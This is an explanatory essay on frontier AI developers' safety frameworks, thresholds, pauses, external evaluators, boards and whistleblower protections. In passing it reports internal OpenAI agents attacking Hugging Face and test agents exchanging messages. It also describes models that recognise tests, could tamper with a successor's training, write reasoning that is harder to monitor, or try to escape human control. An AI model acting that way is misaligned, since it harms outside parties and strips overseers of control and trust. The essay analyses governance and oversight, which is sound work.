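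The developer then sets a capability threshold for each danger. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. Google calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level. The April 2026 version added lower thresholds for some dangers, so that Google can respond to significant risks before they become severe.

Models improve between tests, so Google also sets an alert threshold below the critical level. If the critical level corresponds to 80 percent on some test, and a model could gain up to 15 points before Google tests it again, the alert should go off at 65 percent. Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods.

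If a model sets off the alert, Google draws up a response plan. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, and deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring its users, limit what people can do with it. Google then assesses the remaining risk. For a model at a critical level, the assessment includes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. If the company finds the risk acceptable, it can release the model, and it publishes some of its reasoning.

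None of the three leading frameworks defines "acceptable" numerically, so two honest managers could follow every step of the same framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and wants safeguards to balance safety with innovation.

### One commitment, from threshold to release

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is the best recent example of an if-then commitment in use. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical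 standard.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, describes the company's response. OpenAI introduced stricter security for its more capable models, including isolated test environments and better protection of their weights. It monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would ask government agencies and some safety organisations to test the model. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls and allowed the rest to continue.

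OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, the first of its models to get this rating, according to a Korean analysis, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026). Expert testers had seen it find unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working attacks on them (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026). Three days later, Fadilpašić reported that the company was releasing it anyway (*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026).

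OpenAI can make a reasonable case that it kept its promise. In August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it had new controls in place by the time it made the formal ruling. But the framework never defined a Critical standard for safeguards. OpenAI wrote that standard when a valuable model already depended on it, then judged that the model met it. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. The Korean analysis, written after the ruling, still used the 2025 version, so OpenAI seems to have reached the threshold without that update.

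One of the new safeguards also looks weaker than it did in August. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to InfoQ, the document OpenAI published with the finished model reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor that reasoning.

The commitment changed what OpenAI did. The company published an embarrassing finding within a day, restricted work on its most valuable new model and probably delayed the release by some weeks, though this was less than a literal reading of "halt further development" would suggest.

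### Who decides, and what binds them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the newest of the three main frameworks. The table shows all three as of early December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main promise at the highest thresholds | Carry out its own safety plan and publish risk reports; delay only in certain cases | Halt development until safeguards meet a Critical standard | Bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release, and for some dangers before high-risk internal use |
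| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Usually no duty to delay | May lower its own safeguards, under conditions | May count the extra risk from its own release as low |

In all three companies, insiders decide whether to go ahead. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must also approve the risk report. Google's framework has had a governance section since April, but the critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

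Each company can also rewrite its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

State law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which should make the promises harder to break. However, Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the legal requirements. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework covers internal practices that go beyond the law. If the state can enforce only the compliance documents, a company could break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking the law. No court has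 yet decided whether the state can enforce those policies too.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety commitments. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for the danger those capabilities pose. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

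The clause appears to still be in place. When OpenAI published its legal framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still tests models against the High and Critical levels. OpenAI did not mention the exception when it announced its concerns about Astra. But a powerful model with public weights could come close to meeting the first condition, because users can often remove its safeguards.

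The exception is fairly narrow on paper, and the rule itself may be the larger weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment".

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and its central promise was the strictest in the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would have to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability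 level.

Version 3.0 removed this promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally". The company also publishes a roadmap of safety work, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

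The policy presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine the same reason, saying that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training and that one company's promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

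Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read a draft and told Time that the change was understandable. But he took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment that caused alarm.

Anthropic defends the new policy as more honest and more open. The policy requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to say when those risks are high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. After readers asked whether the company could still pause, it added a sentence in April confirming that it could. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise has no test or threshold, so outsiders could not tell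 if the company had broken it.

Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the promise openly. "Acceptable" was vague in the old policy too, so a less candid company could have kept the wording and declared its safeguards adequate. But the timing supports Painter's concern, because Anthropic removed the promise just as it was becoming likely to constrain the company. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

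The collective action problem was also still a prediction. The policy says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the promise and added an exception like OpenAI's, which applies only after a rival has acted recklessly.

Anthropic reversed the burden of proof. An appendix commits it to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good. When the companies don't know what their rivals are doing, OpenAI must keep its full safeguards, but the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay.

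A developer with a lead of a few months will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up, and companies do not show each other their safety work. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a competitor would see much less than METR did.

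### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold

Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic met one of its most important thresholds, the one for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors this on 10 November, basing its conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain.

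There are two ways to reach this threshold under the policy. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could plausibly be a large part of the reason that progress had doubled, with still faster progress likely to follow. Doubling means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain.

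Anthropic had revised the definition in July so that AI's contribution would not count if it only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Even with a precise definition, it is hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed it by mid-July.

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' motives, and risk reports with outside review. Most of these measures would be useful, but none is conditional on the results. If the tests went badly, the policy would require Anthropic to report this, and the chief executive and his colleagues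 would decide what to do next.

The old policy might have required a pause at this point, but nobody can be sure because its thresholds were different. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The public learned about it from an amendment to a share prospectus.

Anthropic's record on smaller promises is better. In 2024 it reported several lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed a system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The company had compared the system with the combined efforts of outsiders it pays to find such flaws. Anthropic both set this goal and graded the result, but had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Developers seem to keep promises to do more safety work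 much more reliably than promises to stop.

### Restraint that did occur

Developers have also held back when no framework clearly required it. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

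Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up almost half of it. If the model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, starting six weeks late would cost about $1.2 billion. The real cost may be lower, since researchers can improve the design while they wait and the company can use its computers for something else.

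Outsiders cannot easily check Amodei's account of the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and big projects often start late for ordinary reasons. An evaluator working inside the company could compare the delay with internal plans.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to consider. If a model takes 120 days to build, as in the earlier example, the wait makes the cycle 12 percent longer, so for now it slows Anthropic only a little. The commitment is even harder to verify than the training delay, because Anthropic decides which models count and outsiders cannot see the research it restricts.

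A decision not to release a model is easier to check, because customers can see whether it is on sale. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI pulled a planned release in late September after widespread security worries. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the safety document for GPT-6.2. Both companies gave up sales by pausing, but neither has published an estimate of how much.

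The Chinese developer Moonshot changed the model itself. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That doubled the share of tasks it failed, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. Moonshot gave up some ability that customers who defend computer systems would have paid for, and still released a model that was much better at hacking than its last one.

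Outsiders can check more of Moonshot's restraint than of Anthropic's delay. Moonshot has published the weights, so anyone can run the hacking test on the finished model. To check the 90.5 percent figure, they would also need the version trained on the full data. Publishing the weights also makes the restraint less durable, because a criminal with enough skill and computing power could train the model on the missing material, and Moonshot could not then take the model back.

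### What makes it hard to stop alone

In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best models on public sale. American rivals may be closer. A leading developer can expect to keep a small lead if it pauses for two months, but will probably lose it if it pauses for a year.

Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate. But he counted $131 billion in hand before the share sale, so the company can afford to lose a few weeks of sales. A long pause would be harder to afford, because revenue could fall behind while the payments continued. In October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay announced a month later suggests that he was a little too pessimistic, though it is a small part of what Amodei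 wants the industry to do.

The most serious argument against pausing is that it may put a more careless company in front. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster, and six months of safety work would reduce this to 1 percent. If a careless rival takes the lead during those six months, the chance is 8 percent. Let p be the probability that this happens. The chance of disaster with a pause is then

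8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p percent

The pause is safer than going ahead if 1 + 7p is less than 4, so if p is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. With a three-month lead and a six-month pause, p could well be higher than that, in which case Kaplan's argument is correct. A six-week pause would achieve less, but the developer would probably still be ahead at the end of it, so the argument is a weak excuse for refusing even a short delay.

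Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on these numbers, and developers are poor judges of them. If the rival's risk were 5 percent instead of 8, the six-month pause would be worthwhile unless the rival was more than 75 percent likely to take the lead. Every developer has a commercial reason to think that its rivals are careless and close behind. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all believe this about each other, none of them will pause, even if all three are equally careful. The argument also assumes that the rival won't slow down, but a follower that learns from the leader's released models may do so when the releases stop.

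### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also avoid the risks of release by keeping a model for its own use. In late November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Withholding a model would stop criminals from using it unless they stole it. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI.

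Keeping a model internal is also a weak form of restraint in the race. The company can still use the model to build the next one, which may be its most valuable use. Rivals would not know how far ahead the company was, and might assume it had a large lead and speed up.

The frameworks cover internal use unevenly. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. OpenAI covers internal agents if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed, but it may decide this some time after its staff start using the model. A company that pauses releases could therefore leave the public knowing less about the most dangerous models, unless it also reports on the models it keeps for internal use.

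### What an example can achieve

Amodei responds to all these obstacles by arguing that restraint shows other companies and governments what is possible. There is good evidence that safety practices spread. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI acknowledges in its footnotes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing dangers.

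These practices have also become part of the law. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators find it much easier to require something that several companies already do, because the companies cannot say that it is impossible or ruinous. The 14-day wait could be useful in the same way. If Anthropic can show after a year that it kept to the wait and remained competitive, its rivals will find it harder to tell Congress that a longer wait would destroy them. Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

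Weaker practices may spread as well. By April 2026, all three leading frameworks took some account of what rivals do. The companies may have done this independently, since they face the same competition, but a developer that wants to loosen its promises can now point to the others. Where a law only requires companies to follow their own frameworks, loosening a framework also loosens the legal requirement.

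A legislature could also write into law the strict promise that Anthropic gave up, which was to have adequate safeguards before training a dangerous model. Anthropic said that one company could not do this alone, but did not say that the requirement was wrong. In its policy, it concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to hold every frontier developer to the same standard. If a law required all of them to have the safeguards first, Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise would no longer apply to any competitor the law could reach.

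## Can outsiders, boards and employees hold a developer to its promises?

Managers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide whether their own companies have followed their safety policies. Directors, employees and outside evaluators could check those decisions. How well these checks work depends on who pays the checkers, who appoints them, what they can see, and whether anyone can stop the work if they find a problem.

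### Tests, audits and embedded evaluators

A one-time test of a finished model is the lightest outside check. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to it for ten working days. METR also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one member of staff. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, it said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, or how well aligned the model was. Someone who hears only that METR tested the model could easily assume that it checked both.

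Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal prototype, supports the argument.

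An audit compares what a company does with a standard or with the company's own claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that AI safety is ready for audits. She points out that developers rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Auditors can still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, but a company could pass that kind of audit with a dangerous model.

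Evaluators embedded in a company can watch how it trains and uses models between releases. The table compares these checks with bank supervision, which Amodei cites as the precedent for embedding.

| Check | Who pays | Who appoints | What they can see | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's one-time tests, September 2026 | Not the developer | Developer | One model for ten days, and what the developer tells them | No |
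| METR's evaluators inside Anthropic | Not the developer, though METR accepts free use of models | Developer | Much of what employees see | No |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Probably the developer | Developer | Not specified | No |
| Bank supervisor | Government, partly through fees on banks | Government | Whatever they ask for | Yes, through their agency |

Who appoints and pays an auditor can strongly affect how honestly the auditor reports. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. According to their 2013 paper, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the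 limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let a regulator assign the evaluators. Under both the accord and Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the developer chooses the evaluator.

### What METR has done at Anthropic

Anthropic was not the first developer to give outsiders access. In a one-month pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

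In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would permanently have embedded evaluators, who would verify that it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team began getting employee-like access in October. The company was also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially.

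METR has six people working in Anthropic's offices, using Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto a whole report (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had been able to veto at least one of METR's earlier reviews.

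METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which started before the embedded team did, shows the effect redactions can have. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the evaluators spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. AP (2026) reported the main result the same day.

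Anthropic said it made heavy redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if the race is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers had to take METR's word for much of the argument. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

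*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If legislators or a regulator read the full version in confidence, they could check METR's reasoning without helping Anthropic's rivals.

Some evidence suggests that publishing findings influences Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In November, five days after METR's study, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra had already said that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic gave its own reasons, so METR may not have caused the announcement, but the study would have made it awkward to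 keep denying that the threshold was near.

### METR's review of the risk report

On 20 October, METR published another review, this time of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that the faults it knew about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed. Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

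For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed to it under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

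Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

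If a risk is low only because models have limited ability, it will not stay low as they improve. METR's review appeared 14 weeks after the date the report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in six months. By then it had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Jurkovic and colleagues' findings were therefore fairly reassuring about models that were no longer Anthropic's newest, but worrying about the methods the company would use on the next ones. An embedded team could at least shorten the delay.

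### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank with its supervisor, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time.

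Most of these facts are hard to dispute, and an accounting firm with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. But METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captured evaluator. METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, and found it plausible that the company had crossed an important threshold without declaring it. Anthropic also gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote. But nobody has seen METR tell Anthropic to hold back a model worth billions of dollars. Both would be under far more pressure in that situation, and the right to end the arrangement would matter most.

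Legal powers do not guarantee that supervisors will act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve's supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and could have forced the bank to fix them sooner.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed President Trump's safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

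1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

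The accord sensibly applies internal controls to training, so they would cover a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The auditor also reports directly to the board, which makes it harder for managers to hide bad news. But if the directors ignore a serious warning, the auditor has nobody else to tell under the accord.

The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". It might have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely told customers or investors it was following the accord could face a claim for deceiving them. The signatories also accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense.

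The evidence of compliance is limited so far. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place when the companies signed. Anthropic cited the accord when it gave METR's team access in October. The companies had no deadlines until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet, also by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

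Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Better evidence than a contract would be an auditor's finding that a company's controls had failed, followed by proof that the company had fixed them.

### Directors with a public mission

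Unlike an evaluator, a board can order the company to stop. Directors of an ordinary company might worry that shareholders would sue them for sacrificing profit. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which reduces this worry. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

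This allows directors to be careful but puts little pressure on them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so a victim like Hugging Face cannot, and courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. To sue, shareholders must own 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent would cost $20 billion. Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier for a worried charity to take the directors to court, although the charity would probably lose.

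Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the normal shareholder structure, elects a majority of the company's board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. According to the prospectus, a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. They would lose the vote if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend that power.

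This structure protects Anthropic quite well from investors who dislike a delay. Public shareholders could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders or replace most of the directors. The structure does less to protect the public from a mistake by the founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust could elect directors willing to dismiss Amodei, but it cannot order the company to stop training a model. The trust's independence also depends on who must agree to amend it. In 2023 Anthropic explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If anything like that rule survived the share sale, the founders' votes would probably decide whether the trust is changed.

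At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them. The foundation kept about 26 percent of the shares when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, but its control comes from special voting rights. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a promise that the directors would consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

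On paper, this is the stronger arrangement for stopping a release, because one committee holds that specific power. But at the start, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, and Altman sat on both. The committee's power mainly covers releases, so it might not have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the committee works, since it may get its way in private without issuing a formal order.

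### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no right to stop them, and even Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. Many employees had money at stake too, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

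The directors had the legal right to run the company, but most of its value would have left with the staff. The threat was believable because Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them all. The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if they dismissed Amodei. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could not survive long without its researchers, and any large rival would gladly hire them.

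The crisis is weak evidence that boards are powerless, because it did not show whether staff would rebel against a board that gave them evidence of a dangerous model. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not assess. A law firm's review for the new board later found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. A smaller step might also have gone better. Delaying one release for two months threatens nobody's job, and employees may even agree with it, so a board could probably use a narrow power to halt a release more easily than the power to dismiss a chief executive.

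### What employees can do

Employees know more about a developer's conduct than any evaluator does, and often more than the directors do. But they are in an awkward position to use that knowledge, because the company pays them, can dismiss them, and often gives them shares that would lose value in a scandal.

The simplest thing an employee can do is warn a manager. According to the New York Times report of September 2026, OpenAI executives dismissed such warnings. OpenAI's own account from August attributed the missed signs in May mainly to a failure to connect them. Both accounts could be true of different people. If executives understood the danger and went ahead, staff needed a way to reach someone above them, such as a hotline. A hotline would have helped little if nobody understood the danger, and OpenAI would instead have needed better procedures for following up odd events.

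California's SB 53 is meant to let staff raise concerns without going through their managers. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They may not punish these employees for going to the state attorney general or federal authorities. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

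These conditions are narrow. An engineer who does not work on safety would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Someone who saw test agents exchanging messages in May 2026 might not have been able to show a danger large enough to count as catastrophic under the law. Because reports are quarterly, a warning from late May might also not have reached OpenAI's directors until late August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

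Contracts can silence employees even when the law protects them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares, and the company dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements when staff raise concerns about risk, to let staff report those concerns anonymously to directors and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

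Employees can also refuse to do the work. One engineer who refuses changes little, because a colleague can usually take over, but a developer cannot quickly replace the few dozen people who know how to run its largest training jobs. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Staff pressure worked while many people felt strongly about the issue, but nothing more permanent bound Google to its promise.

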